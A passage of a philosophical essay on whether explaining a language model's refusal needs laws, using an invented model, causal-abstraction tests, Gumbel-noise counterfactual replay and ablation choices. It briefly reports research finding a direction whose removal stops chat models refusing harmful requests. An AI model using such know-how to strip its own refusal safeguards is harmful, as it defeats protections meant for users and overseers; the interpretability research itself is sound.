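Other accounts of laws are stricter. Carroll reports in *Nailed to Hume's Cross?* that Lewis counts a generalisation as a law if it belongs to every true system that best combines simplicity and strength. A list of billions of learned numbers, all concerning one artefact, would be a poor candidate. It looks more like a consequence of physics and the way people built and trained the machine. Maudlin takes a similar view of his word processor. It is true, and useful to know, that pressing a key makes the letter appear, but if the letter fails to appear, the computer is broken and no law of nature has been violated. Likewise, a server that returns the wrong logits because of faulty memory violates no law of nature.

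Part of the deduction is the arithmetic by which these weights and this input yield these logits. That arithmetic would be true even if nobody had ever built the machine, and no account of laws counts it as a law of nature. The empirical part is that the hardware reliably carries out the arithmetic. It does so for any copy of the weights, so the rule covers every server that runs the model, but not a model with other weights.

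A bigger problem for the law theorist is that the deduction can be complete and still explain very little. An engineer can carry it out by rerunning the prompt without any edit, but learns only that the model refuses again. A person doing it by hand, at one multiplication per second, would need more than thirty years to get through the weights of a one-billion-weight model, which is small by current standards, and would then have the scores for only a single token. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* reports that Wesley Salmon came to a related view. He thought that a being who could predict everything from the laws and the initial conditions would still lack scientific understanding, because it would have no concept of causal relevance.

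Salmon also showed that a valid deduction can include irrelevant facts. From the law that no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, it follows that a particular man who takes them will not, but the pills don't explain why. The same problem can arise with the invented model. Whenever $F_1$ is at least 2, the margin is at least 1, whatever the user's apparent age. So refusal is the likelier response whenever $F_1$ is at least 2 and the prompt contains the word "please". If the painkiller question did contain "please", one could deduce the likelier response from this generalisation, although the word had no effect on either feature. The deduction alone would not reveal this mistake, but deleting the word and running the model again would.

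The deduction also gets only as far as the logits, because the software then picks a token at random. Hempel had a second account for outcomes that involve chance, in which a statistical law has to make the event highly probable. The invented model's refusal qualifies because it had a probability of 0.82. If the model had answered instead, with a probability of 0.18, Hempel's account could not have explained the answer, even though the formula and the feature values would have been the same. Whether his account can explain a response also depends on how one describes it. If a refusal is thirty tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9, the exact wording has a probability of about 0.04, so the account could explain why the model refused but not why it refused in those words.

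### Can an unknown law make an explanation informative?

The attempt to find a law behind every ordinary causal explanation is called the hidden structure strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* distinguishes two versions, both with some basis in Hempel. In the first, the law is already part of what the speaker means, while in the second, a deduction from laws is an ideal by which we should judge the speaker's explanation.

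On the first version, it is hard to say which law the speaker means. The law behind the knee and the inkwell might be a rough generalisation about knees and desks, the classical mechanics of collisions, or quantum mechanics. The candidates for the refusal are the formula in terms of features, the full set of weights, and the physics of the chips, and the engineer's sentence doesn't seem to be about all three.

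The second version depends on the ideal being worth approaching. The encyclopedia gives reason to doubt that an explanation in economics would improve by conveying more of the underlying physics, most of which would be irrelevant and impossible to compute with. The same doubt applies to a model's weights, because listing another million of them would bring a report closer to the complete deduction without making it a better explanation.

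The singularist's main objection applies to both versions. Explanations are supposed to provide understanding, and many people who understand that a knee tipped over the inkwell have never heard of a deductive argument or a law of nature. The explanation must inform them through something they can grasp, so it can't be through a law they don't know. Woodward's answer is that they learn when the outcome would have been different, which is at least something they do know.

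Law theorists can reply that partial information can still explain. Peter Railton imagined an ideal text that contains every causal and law-related fact relevant to an event, and held that ordinary explanations work by reducing people's uncertainty about what is in it. The engineer's report would then explain the refusal because it rules out every version of the text in which the refusal doesn't depend on $F_1$. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Railton's proposal counts far too many statements as explanations. "The ideal text has more than a hundred words" also reduces uncertainty about the text, so it would count as an explanation. A statement of how many weights the model has would presumably count too.

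The natural fix is to count only information about what the outcome depends on. This excludes the length of the text and keeps the engineer's report, but it also concedes most of what the singularist wanted. People now find the report informative because it identifies a dependence, which they can know about without knowing the law behind it. The law theorist can still say that a law makes the report true, but not that the law is why people find it informative.

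A weaker version of Hempel's comparison with the hidden treasure still holds. The engineer could not have worked out which of the two formulas that fitted the painkiller runs was right just from knowing that some law existed. Knowing the law itself would have settled what the feature does on other prompts, even if the original refusal already had an explanation.

### Which law each argument establishes

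Hempel's argument requires only that the outcome always follows in circumstances like these, and the circumstances can include everything else about the prompt. The implied law may therefore be no more than that this network, given this prompt, always produces these logits. His view seems the most demanding because the law would be about one feature across inputs if it used the kinds of event in the engineer's report, high drug-dose activity and refusal. His argument doesn't guarantee that it will use them. Hempel called a law that just covers the conditions cited a "minimal covering law", and thought that science should aim for something broader.

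Such a law need not tell us much about the feature. The formula in which the two features interact is an exact law of its invented network, but when $F_2$ is above 2.5, raising $F_1$ makes a refusal less probable. So "this feature promotes refusals" is not a law of that network.

Davidson's principle requires only that a cause and its effect fall under some law when described in some way, and the rule in the weights satisfies it. The argument from counterfactuals requires a law that covers edited states as well as ordinary inputs, because an ablation can produce internal activity that no prompt would produce. The weights also provide this law, since they determine what the later layers compute from any activity, but it applies to only one network.

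None of the arguments establishes a law that holds across a class of models. If the developer trained the same architecture again from a different random starting point, the new model would have different weights and its own exact rule. Its refusals could depend on entirely different features, and the laws that Hempel, Davidson and Maudlin each require would still exist.

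## The view that regularities of limited range are enough

James Woodward later took a position between requiring laws and explaining without them. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argued that an explanation needs a generalisation, but that the generalisation can have exceptions. It only has to keep holding when someone changes the cause within some range.

### Stability comes in degrees

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) reports that, for Woodward, an explanation must combine a generalisation linking the cause to the effect with the actual value of the cause. Together these must yield the outcome that occurred and show how it would have differed if an intervention had given the cause another value. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect the outcome only through that cause.

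Under Hooke's law, for example, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched. This holds only up to a point, because a spring stretched too far will break. Within that range, the law correctly predicts how changing the spring's length would change the force. Woodward calls this kind of stability invariance. Newton's law of gravitation also fails where relativistic effects become important, but it holds over a far wider range. On Woodward's view, we call a generalisation a law of nature when its range is very wide and it gives precise predictions. Hooke's "law" doesn't meet that standard, but it can still explain.

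The engineer can find a generalisation of this sort on the painkiller question by giving the drug-dose feature many different values instead of only zero. With the youth feature at its actual value of 1, the refusal margin is

$$m=1.5\,F_1-1.5,$$

so the model is more likely to refuse whenever $F_1$ is above 1. This holds for every value of $F_1$ that the engineer could write in.

It also holds in both of the invented networks that fitted the original runs. The effects of the two features add up in one network and the features interact in the other, but both formulas reduce to the same line when $F_2$ is fixed at 1. The engineer therefore can't tell the networks apart on this prompt by intervening on the drug-dose feature, however many times they do it. They have to vary a background condition, meaning something the generalisation doesn't mention, such as how young the user seems. The Stanford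 Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats stability under interventions on the cause as more important for judging an explanation, but stability across backgrounds seems at least as important for an engineer who wants to apply the explanation to other prompts.

Woodward requires only that a generalisation hold under at least some interventions, and the original ablation meets this condition. Beyond that, an explanation is deeper the more it shows about what the outcome depends on. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body near the ground, while Newton's also shows how that speed depends on the mass of the earth and the body's height. Likewise, the full formula for the refusal margin explains more than the line above, because it includes the effect of the user's apparent age.

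Critics including Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake have objected that, by this standard, the most detailed explanation is always the best. That would be awkward for networks, because the best explanation would then be a complete list of the weights. Woodward has since argued that coarse variables can make finer ones irrelevant. For example, given the temperature and pressure of a gas, the details of its molecules may make almost no further difference to the behaviour in question. In the invented model, nothing else affects the margin once $F_1$ and $F_2$ are fixed. For a real model, an engineer could test this by holding the features fixed and changing the rest of the activity.

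### What the dependence rests on

The philosopher Stathis Psillos doubted that Woodward could do without laws. Experiments provide evidence for claims about what would happen under an intervention, but Psillos thought that something must also make those claims true, and that it is hard to say what without bringing in laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward answers that an ordinary scientific explanation of why such a claim is true needs no further metaphysical account. For example, Newtonian gravity explains why a bottle would fall if someone dropped it.

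For a network, the weights provide this ordinary explanation. Psillos's doubt, like Davidson's argument, is about what makes the engineer's finding true, not what the engineer has to state.

Stuart Glennan thinks that singular causal relations rest on particular mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activity produces an outcome. *Singular and General Causal Relations* (Glennan 2011) takes the singularist view that individual causal relations are more basic than general ones. For example, if the heat of a stove melted some butter last night, the general claim that heat melts butter is true because it correctly describes cases like that one.

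Christopher Hitchcock's objection shows that the relationship isn't quite so simple. Eating a kilogram of uranium-235 causes death, but nobody has died that way, so there are no individual cases for the general claim to describe. Glennan replies that the claim is about what would happen to each person who ate it. The singularist view then depends on singular claims about what would have happened, and he has to show that these don't themselves rely on general truths, which he hopes to do by appealing to mechanisms.

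The proposal suits networks in one respect, because the engineer can inspect the whole mechanism that produced the refusal. But the same weights would produce the same result on any other run with the same activity, so a description of the mechanism also describes a regularity of that network. Glennan's and Woodward's views then differ over whether the regularity or the particular case is more basic, and the engineer would run the same experiments whichever view is correct.

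Glennan also separates causes that produce an effect from causes that make a difference to it. A driver who fails to brake makes a difference to a collision, but the car's momentum produces it. He reports an argument by Federica Russo and Jon Williamson that medicine needs evidence of both kinds. To conclude that a heart attack caused a death, a doctor needs to know that a biological route connects the two and that the heart attack made a difference. An ablation provides direct evidence that a feature made a difference to the output. To show how the feature helped produce the output, the engineer would have to trace how its activity affected the later layers.

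### Testing a simple account against the network

Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues formalised, gives researchers a way to test a regularity of limited range. They propose a simple account $H$ of the network $N$, with only a few variables, and a translation $\tau$ from the states of the network to the states of the account. They also match each permitted intervention $i$ on the network with an intervention $\omega(i)$ on the account. In simplified form, the account fits if, for every input $x$ in a chosen set and every permitted intervention,

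$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big)=H_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result into the simple account gives the same result as translating first and making the matching change in the account. A common test is the interchange intervention, in which researchers copy part of the internal activity from a run on one input into a run on another, then check whether the output is what the simple account predicts.

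Suppose the engineer's account is that the model refuses exactly when a prompt asks about a drug dose. The translation counts $F_1=2$ as "yes" and $F_1=0$ as "no". The engineer copies the zero from a cooking question into five dose questions from users who seem to differ in age. The account predicts that the model will refuse every original dose question (a positive margin) and answer every edited one (a negative margin).

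| $F_2$ | Original question, either network | Edited, features add up | Edited, features interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

Both networks refuse all the original questions, as predicted. After the edit, the account is right about four of the five questions in the network where the effects are additive, and it would hold for any $F_2$ below 4. In the network where the features interact, it is right about only two, and it fails once $F_2$ exceeds 1.6. But if the engineer had tested only the questions with $F_2$ at 0 or 1, the account would have scored perfectly in both networks. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were tested.

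The exercise also suggests that an ablation report should state the range in which its result holds. For the second network, the engineer could say that changing $F_1$ from 2 to 0 turns a likely refusal into a likely answer on dose questions, provided that $F_2$ is below 1.6. This regularity concerns one feature in one network and has many exceptions outside its range, but Woodward would accept it as part of an explanation. Someone working on a real model wouldn't have the formula, so they could list the prompts and values they tested but would have to infer what happens in between.

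With a large model, researchers also have to find the part of the activity that matches each variable. In 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues found such a match between Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights, and an account with two yes-or-no variables. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, point out that a high score may come from the search itself, which looks for whatever parts of the activity make the account fit. A match is more credible if it also predicts the results of interventions on prompts the search didn't use.

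### Stating what the evidence leaves open

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say more than which prompts they tested. They argue that a causal claim should begin with an estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. For the effect of removing the feature, the engineer might mean the fall in the refusal margin on the painkiller question, which is 3 in both invented networks. Or the engineer might mean the average fall over the five dose questions in the table, which differs between them. It is 3 in the network where the effects add up and 0.6 in the one where the features interact.

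Researchers should also state the intervention class, meaning the manipulations their claim covers, and the equivalence class, meaning all the hypotheses their evidence can't distinguish. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the second idea with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, the two networks can't be told apart by the painkiller question alone, but varying the user's apparent age reveals how they differ. A report based only on the painkiller question should say that both formulas remain possible.

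In a pilot audit, Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, read 50 papers containing 186 published claims. It ranked each claim's method and wording on a three-step scale: correlations, effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case or about a unique mechanism. The wording ranked above the method in 53.5% of the claims, which could therefore be read as stronger than their evidence. In a typical case, researchers had edited some internal activity and then wrote of "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if no other circuit could produce it.

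That figure depends on how one counts. It drops to 47% without the cases that depend only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". When the same model rated the claims again through an automated procedure with a fixed prompt, it found a gap in 41.9% of them. Seven language models agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was, and even that agreement is weak evidence that their ratings were right, because they had probably all been trained on the same literature. Joshi and colleagues also counted "may encode" the same as "encodes". The audit is good evidence that loose causal wording is common, but the exact rate is uncertain.

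Lin and Liu borrow a similar rule from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the assumptions that let them infer it from their data. They want interpretability papers to list such assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. For experiments that overwrite internal activity, these include that the edited parts account for every causal pathway, that the edit doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the measured output captures the behaviour of interest. The last assumption is easy to overlook. It could fail if an experiment measured only whether the model opens with an apology, since the model might stop apologising and still not tell the user the dose.

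Lin and Liu searched the main text of ten papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They also had two people code another 30 papers, and report that none of those had such a section. This result is much weaker, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, which don't show whether the full paper has such a section. The coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions. Since Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, the audit can't establish how common the omission is across the field.

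How much an engineer has to disclose should depend on the claim. An engineer who says that the drug-dose feature is *the* mechanism of refusal has to assume that no other pathway matters. That assumption isn't needed to say only that ablating the feature changed the margin on one prompt.

### When a finding should carry over to another model

Suppose the company replaces its chat model, and the engineer wants to know whether a drug-dose feature also causes the new model's refusals. Regularities limited to the old network can't establish this, so the engineer needs either a new experiment or a law about a class that includes both models. Trott proposes five ways in which components of different models might correspond. The evidence for them is uneven, and much of it concerns attention heads. Induction heads, for example, detect that a token has appeared before and help predict that whatever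 followed it then will follow it again.

| Kind of correspondence | What the models share | Evidence Trott gives |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Induction heads appear in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which components appear | Several specialised circuits begin forming after about 2 to 10 billion tokens |
| Positional | The same layer, or a similar relative depth | Induction heads tend to occur at similar relative depths, but heads that attend to the preceding token vary more |
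| Relational | The way components connect to one another | Induction heads work with heads that attend to the preceding token, and models trained on different languages have similar circuits |
| Configurational | The same region or geometric arrangement of weights or activity | Trott suggests this as a possibility but cites no specific finding |

Trott's own test provides the best evidence for developmental correspondence. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the preceding token over the course of training, though larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply. But Trott identified the heads by where they attended and didn't check what the models used them for. The test therefore didn't cover functional correspondence, which Trott regards as the minimum for saying that two models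 have the same circuit. All the models were also small, with at most 410 million weights, and were trained on the same data.

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that each of 13 openly available chat models had a direction in its activity whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. They found the direction separately for each model, so this is a functional regularity. It suggests that a law about how chat models refuse may be possible, but the direction concerned refusal in general, so the result doesn't show that any of these models had a feature for drug doses. Joshi and colleagues mention this work among the field's successes, but note that other researchers have found similar directions unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

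Establishing a law about all chat models trained to decline risky medical questions would also require a representative sample of such models. Trott acknowledges that such a sample is difficult to get, because organisations release models for their own commercial or research purposes, and few publish versions that differ only in their random starting point. Even a regularity found in every available model might therefore reflect practices that their developers happen to share.

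Woodward would not require such a law to explain the original refusal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a generalisation about a neural circuit in one kind of animal would explain that animal's behaviour no better if other animals had the circuit too, because we would learn nothing more about what the behaviour depends on. By the same reasoning, finding drug-dose features in ten more chat models would not improve the explanation of this refusal. Weslake disagrees. He thinks a generalisation can explain better if it would apply to a wider variety of possible systems, which would give the engineer a reason to look for a law about the model class even to explain a single refusal.

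The singularist can reply that none of this bears on whether the engineer's claim is true. Glennan recalls the myth in which Athena was born when Hephaestus split Zeus's head with an axe. The story is false, but the fact that axes don't generally produce children isn't enough to make it false. If the drug-dose feature caused the refusal on Monday, that remains true even if no feature like it causes a refusal on any other prompt or in any other model. Trott similarly concedes that researchers who want only to describe an individual case don't have to worry about generalisability.

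Woodward's minimum requirement allows this reply, because two values of one feature on one prompt already count as a range. But a range that narrow is of little use to an engineer deciding whether to retrain the model or permanently suppress the feature, since either change would affect thousands of other prompts.

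## Whether a sampled response can be replayed and compared

Ablating the drug-dose feature lowered the probability of a refusal from 0.82 to 0.18. The software sampled the refusal this user received at random, and it would still have produced a refusal almost a fifth of the time without the feature. So the engineer can know exactly how the ablation changes the probabilities without knowing whether it would have changed what this user read.

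### Probabilities, tokens and whole responses

The engineer might want to explain a token's probability, the sampled token, or the whole response. One forward pass with the feature and one without are enough to explain the probability. The sampled token also depends on the sampler, the part of the software that picks a token from the probabilities. A whole response is harder still to explain, because each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change everything after it.

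Even for one token, the explanation depends on which score measures the output. In the experiment with 120 factual questions, Nguyen also ranked the prompt's tokens separately by their influence on the chosen token's logit, probability and log probability. The three rankings agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. One reason is that a prompt token can raise the logits of all the options by the same amount, which leaves their probabilities unchanged.

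For a whole response, the engineer can keep the original text and calculate how probable it is under the ablation, or they can let the ablated model write a new response. Nguyen treats these as different questions. If the refusal is thirty tokens long and the ablation affects only the probability of the first, the probability of that exact text falls to 22% of what it was (0.18 divided by 0.82). The engineer can't tell from this what the model would have written instead, which could be a differently worded refusal. To find out, they have to generate a new response and read it.

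Many attribution methods ignore the influence of earlier generated tokens on later ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces this influence back to the prompt through every intermediate token, which improved attribution quality on multi-step reasoning tasks, with average gains of up to 40%. But the method treats influence as additive and never negative, so it would miss a word that made a refusal less likely.

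### Drawing a token with fixed noise

To say what the software would have drawn, the engineer has to separate chance from calculation. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max method. The software adds a random number $g_v$ to the logit $\ell_v$ of each possible token $v$, and picks the token with the largest sum:

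$$\text{token}=\arg\max_v\,(\ell_v+g_v).$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value no greater than $x$ is $\exp(-\exp(-x))$. With this distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Holding the noise fixed means using the same random numbers in the ablated run as in the original. Since nothing else is random, any difference between the two tokens then comes from the ablation.

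In the invented model there are only two options, so only the difference between their random numbers matters. Let $e$ be the number added to the logit for refusing minus the number added to the logit for answering. The model refuses if

$$m+e>0,$$

which happens with probability $1/(1+\exp(-m))$, as before. The table shows the result for four values of $e$. It includes a milder edit, in which the engineer sets the drug-dose feature to 1.2 instead of zero and the margin falls only to 0.3. (The next section considers which value to write in.)

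| Noise difference $e$ | Original run, $m=1.5$ | Milder edit, $m=0.3$ | Feature at zero, $m=-1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | answers | answers | answers |
| −1 | refuses | answers | answers |
| 0 | refuses | refuses | answers |
| 2 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Probability of refusal over all $e$ | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

If $e$ was −1 when the user asked about painkillers, the milder edit would have changed the refusal to an answer, even though a refusal is still more likely under that edit. If $e$ was 2, setting the feature to zero would not have changed the refusal, even though it makes an answer much more likely than a refusal. An engineer who checked only which response was more likely under each edit would be wrong about this user in both cases.

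### The chance that the ablation would have changed the refusal

Suppose that nobody recorded $e$. The refusal itself still provides some information, because it could have occurred only if $e$ was above $-m_0$, where $m_0$ is the original margin. The ablation, which lowers the margin to $m_1$, would have produced an answer if $e$ was no higher than $-m_1$. Writing $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the probabilities of refusal before and after the ablation, the chance that it would have changed an observed refusal is

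$$\frac{P(-m_0<e\le -m_1)}{P(e>-m_0)}=\frac{p_0-p_1}{p_0}.$$

With $p_0=0.82$ and $p_1=0.18$, this is 0.78. The milder edit gives 0.30. Ablating the youth feature lowers the probability of refusal only to 0.73, which gives 0.11.

This 0.78 is slightly lower than the 0.82 probability that a fresh run of the ablated model ends in an answer, because the refusal rules out the lowest values of $e$, which are the most favourable to an answer.

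The case resembles Woodward's example of a patient who took two drugs and recovered, where we can't tell from the laws and the record of events which drug worked. But if the software uses the Gumbel-max method, $e$ had a definite value, and anyone who stored it could replace 0.78 with a yes or a no.

For longer texts, Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from what the model wrote. At each position, their algorithm draws random numbers that would have made the model choose the observed token, then reuses them in the altered model. Many sets of random numbers fit the same text, so repeating the procedure can give different texts that the altered model might have written.

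### How much depends on the sampler

The formula relies on the assumption that an ablation which makes refusals less probable never turns an answer into a refusal. Fixed Gumbel noise guarantees this when there are two options, since lowering the margin lowers $m+e$. But other samplers can produce the same probabilities without satisfying the assumption.

Suppose the software lists the options from most to least probable, draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks the option whose share of that range contains the number. In the original run, refusing comes first and takes up the range from 0 to 0.82. After the ablation, answering comes first and takes up the same range. Every number that produced a refusal now produces an answer, and vice versa, so the ablation was certain to change what this user received. The probabilities in each run are still 0.82 and 0.18, so the engineer could not identify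 the sampler from any number of separate runs with and without the feature. Ravfogel and colleagues make the same point more generally, that models can imply the same effects for every intervention but different results for what would have happened in a particular case.

The probabilities still limit the chance that an edit would have changed an observed refusal. Whatever the sampler, that chance is between 0.78 and 1 for setting the feature to zero, and between 0.30 and 0.52 for the milder edit. An engineer can therefore say, without knowing the sampler, that the ablation would probably have changed this refusal but the milder edit might well not have.

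Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, favour Gumbel noise because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a replay keeps the original token unless another token has become more probable relative to it. For example, if the software chose between two tokens and drew "A" at a probability of 0.6, and an edit raises that probability to 0.7, the replay will give "A" again. They acknowledge Haugh and Singal's objection that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. The objection is serious in medicine, where nobody can look up the random process behind an outcome, but it matters less here because the engineer can read the sampler's code.

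With more than two options, the formula can fail even with Gumbel noise. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.5, and answers or asks a follow-up question with probability 0.25 each. An edit raises the probability of answering to 0.4 and lowers that of asking to 0.1. The formula gives a zero chance that a refusal would have changed, because the probability of refusal is still 0.5. But answering has become more probable relative to refusing, so with the noise held fixed, about 13% of the refusals would have become answers. The formula is exact only if no alternative becomes less probable relative to refusing. Otherwise it gives a minimum.

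The result also depends on the sampling settings. Software often divides the logits by a number called the temperature before drawing a token. When the temperature is near zero, the noise has little effect and the more likely response is nearly always drawn, so ablating the feature would almost certainly change the refusal, while the milder edit almost certainly would not. Many systems also exclude improbable tokens before drawing. Ravfogel and colleagues treat this exclusion as part of the fixed calculation, but Chatzi and colleagues point out that it removes the general guarantee of stability.

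### Replaying more than one token

Reusing the same noise keeps two long texts alike only briefly. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue with the same noise. The two stories matched until the captain found a legendary island. Lyra then lost everything, while Maeve was reunited with a lost love. Over 4,000 replays in which they changed one token, the texts still stayed closer to the originals with the same noise than with new noise.

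Ravfogel and colleagues took 75 sentences in which GPT2-XL, an older language model, placed the Louvre in Paris. They edited the model's weights to move the museum to Rome, then replayed each sentence with noise inferred from the original. Only 54.6% of the new sentences mentioned Rome, and the others still mentioned Paris. In some of those, the edit may have worked but been too weak to outweigh the noise, as when $e$ is 2. Other details also changed, such as a founding date of 1308 in Paris that became 1108 in Rome.

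The edit may have changed that date directly, or the model may have chosen a new date because it had just written "Rome". To tell which, one could insert "Rome" into the unedited model's text and let it continue with the same noise. The engineer faces a similar problem with anything the ablated model writes after its first token. If an answer about painkillers includes a warning about alcohol, the model may have added the warning only because it had begun to answer.

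### A fact about this case, or only an effect of the intervention?

Joshi and colleagues doubt that rerunning a prompt with an edit is enough to establish what would have happened in the original case. Their audit used a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its highest level is for counterfactual claims about a particular case, and they put the question of what edit would have made a model refuse when a user had got round its safeguards at that level.

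On Pearl's account, answering a counterfactual question takes three steps. The investigator infers the background factors that explain the original run, makes the change, and recalculates the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". An investigator copies in activity from "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the model would have said "Rome". They argue that standard experiments of this kind perform only the second step, because the experiments lack a causal model that specifies what to hold fixed. On this view, most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

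A defender of the engineer can reply that a forward pass is deterministic. The only background factors are the prompt and the weights, and the engineer has both, so there is nothing to infer in the first step. The third step is to run the rest of the network. The network's own computation, as Geiger and colleagues formalised it, is the causal model the engineer supposedly lacks.

This reply seems right for logits. If the engineer reruns the painkiller question with the feature set to zero and gets a margin of −1.5, the margin in the original run would also have been −1.5 with the feature at zero. That result describes a single run, even though researchers usually report averages over prompts. Joshi and colleagues leave open when an edited run coincides with a counterfactual, and the logits of a single forward pass are a case where it does.

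The reply doesn't extend to the sampled token, because the sampling noise is another background factor. When $e$ is 2, the ablation lowers the probability of refusal to 0.18, but this refusal would still have occurred. So sampled text still has Holland's problem of the missing outcome, unless someone stored the noise or can reconstruct it. Joshi and colleagues ask whether researchers can construct tasks in which the two kinds of claim provably differ, and drawing a token after an ablation seems to be one.

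The reply also applies only to quantities the engineer can set directly. "The model would have answered if it hadn't taken this for a dose question" is a claim about a concept, and a rerun can establish it only if the feature corresponds to that concept.

To make a claim about the sampled token, the engineer also needs to know how the sampler turns logits and noise into a token. This rule is general, but it doesn't connect drug-dose features with refusals, and neither does the regularity that the same input always gives the same logits.

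### What a replay needs in practice

Few deployed systems are likely to keep everything a replay requires.

| What to keep | Why the engineer needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact weights and their numerical precision | The company may have updated or compressed the model since |
| The full input, including hidden instructions and earlier messages | A small difference in the text can change the features' values |
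| The results of searches and other tools | The same search may return something else the next day |
| The sampling settings and the random noise | The sampler may otherwise draw different tokens |
| The hardware, software versions and grouping of requests | These can slightly change the logits |

Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step and recreate the noise when they need it. In one common software library, each state takes 16 integers, so a 500-token reply takes 8,000. Storing the noise itself would take 50 million numbers if the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, because each step needs a random number for every possible token. Storing only the generator's initial seed isn't always enough, because if the engineer restarts the reply halfway through, the generator will begin again with the random numbers that belonged to the first token.

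If the ablation leads the model to search for something different, even complete records of the original tool results won't include a result for the new search. The engineer can run that search now, but the result may not be what the model would have received originally.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and an ablation in an earlier layer can change which ones. An engineer therefore has to either rerun the router or keep the original routing. Rerunning it better shows what the model would have done, while keeping the original routing isolates the effects that don't pass through the router. Nguyen tested an attribution method whose scores should add up to a known total. With 200 calculation steps, the scores typically missed that total by 47% when the router was rerun and by 17% when the original routing was kept.

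Even with all this in place, the logits may not match exactly. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if each result is rounded to three significant figures, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the variation that users notice to servers that process several people's requests together. The same batch can give the same result every time, but a user's request may be batched with different ones each time, which can change the order of the additions. A fixed seed doesn't prevent this, because it controls only the sampling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that a different processor model, driver or software library can also change the numbers.

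*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a test that requested thousands of completions from OpenAI's servers with fixed seeds. Differences were rare and occurred at a small number of positions in the text. In tests on researchers' own hardware, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of the top token generally varied more when four processors shared the work than when two did. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones largely removed the variation, so an engineer who controls the hardware can avoid most of it.

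The invented model helps explain why such differences would be rare. Suppose that rounding lowers the refusal margin from 1.5 to 1.499. With the same noise, this would change about one draw in 6,700. If every token in a 500-token reply were as evenly balanced as this one, the chance of at least one change would be about 7%, and the rest of the text could differ after that change. Most tokens in real replies are probably far less evenly balanced.

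Ablating the feature lowers the margin by 3, which is 3,000 times as much, so rounding barely affects the comparison of probabilities at the first token. For a whole response, the engineer should first replay the unedited run several times. If every replay reproduces the refusal word for word, they can attribute a different response in the ablated run to the ablation. If not, they can still compare how often the model refuses with and without the feature over many runs, but they will learn only about the probability of a refusal, not about the particular refusal the user received.

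## What the ablated feature is replaced with

The claim "Without the drug-dose feature, the model would probably have answered" has no definite meaning until the engineer chooses a number to replace the feature's actual value, because the network can't run without some value there. On the painkiller question, the model is more likely to refuse than to answer as long as $F_1$ is above 1. The feature therefore made the difference if the replacement is zero, but not if it is 1.2, the value in the milder edit.

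### Five kinds of replacement

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual replacements and adds a new one. In the table, $D$ is a population of prompts, $X'$ is a random prompt from $D$, and $r$ is the replacement value.

| Replacement | Value of $r$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What if the feature had been inactive? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'\sim D}[F_1(X')]$ | What if it had been at its average level for $D$? |
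| Resampled | $F_1(X')$ | What if its value had come from some other prompt in $D$? |
| Matched prompt | $F_1(x^*)$, where $x^*$ differs from $x$ in one respect | What if its value had been the one this similar prompt produces? |
| Optimised | $\arg\min_r \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{F_1\leftarrow r}(X),f(X)\big)$ | How closely could the model match its usual outputs on $D$ if the feature told it nothing about the prompt? |

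*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model's components, even though setting a component to zero seems the obvious way to remove it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Zero is therefore an ordinary value for the drug-dose feature.

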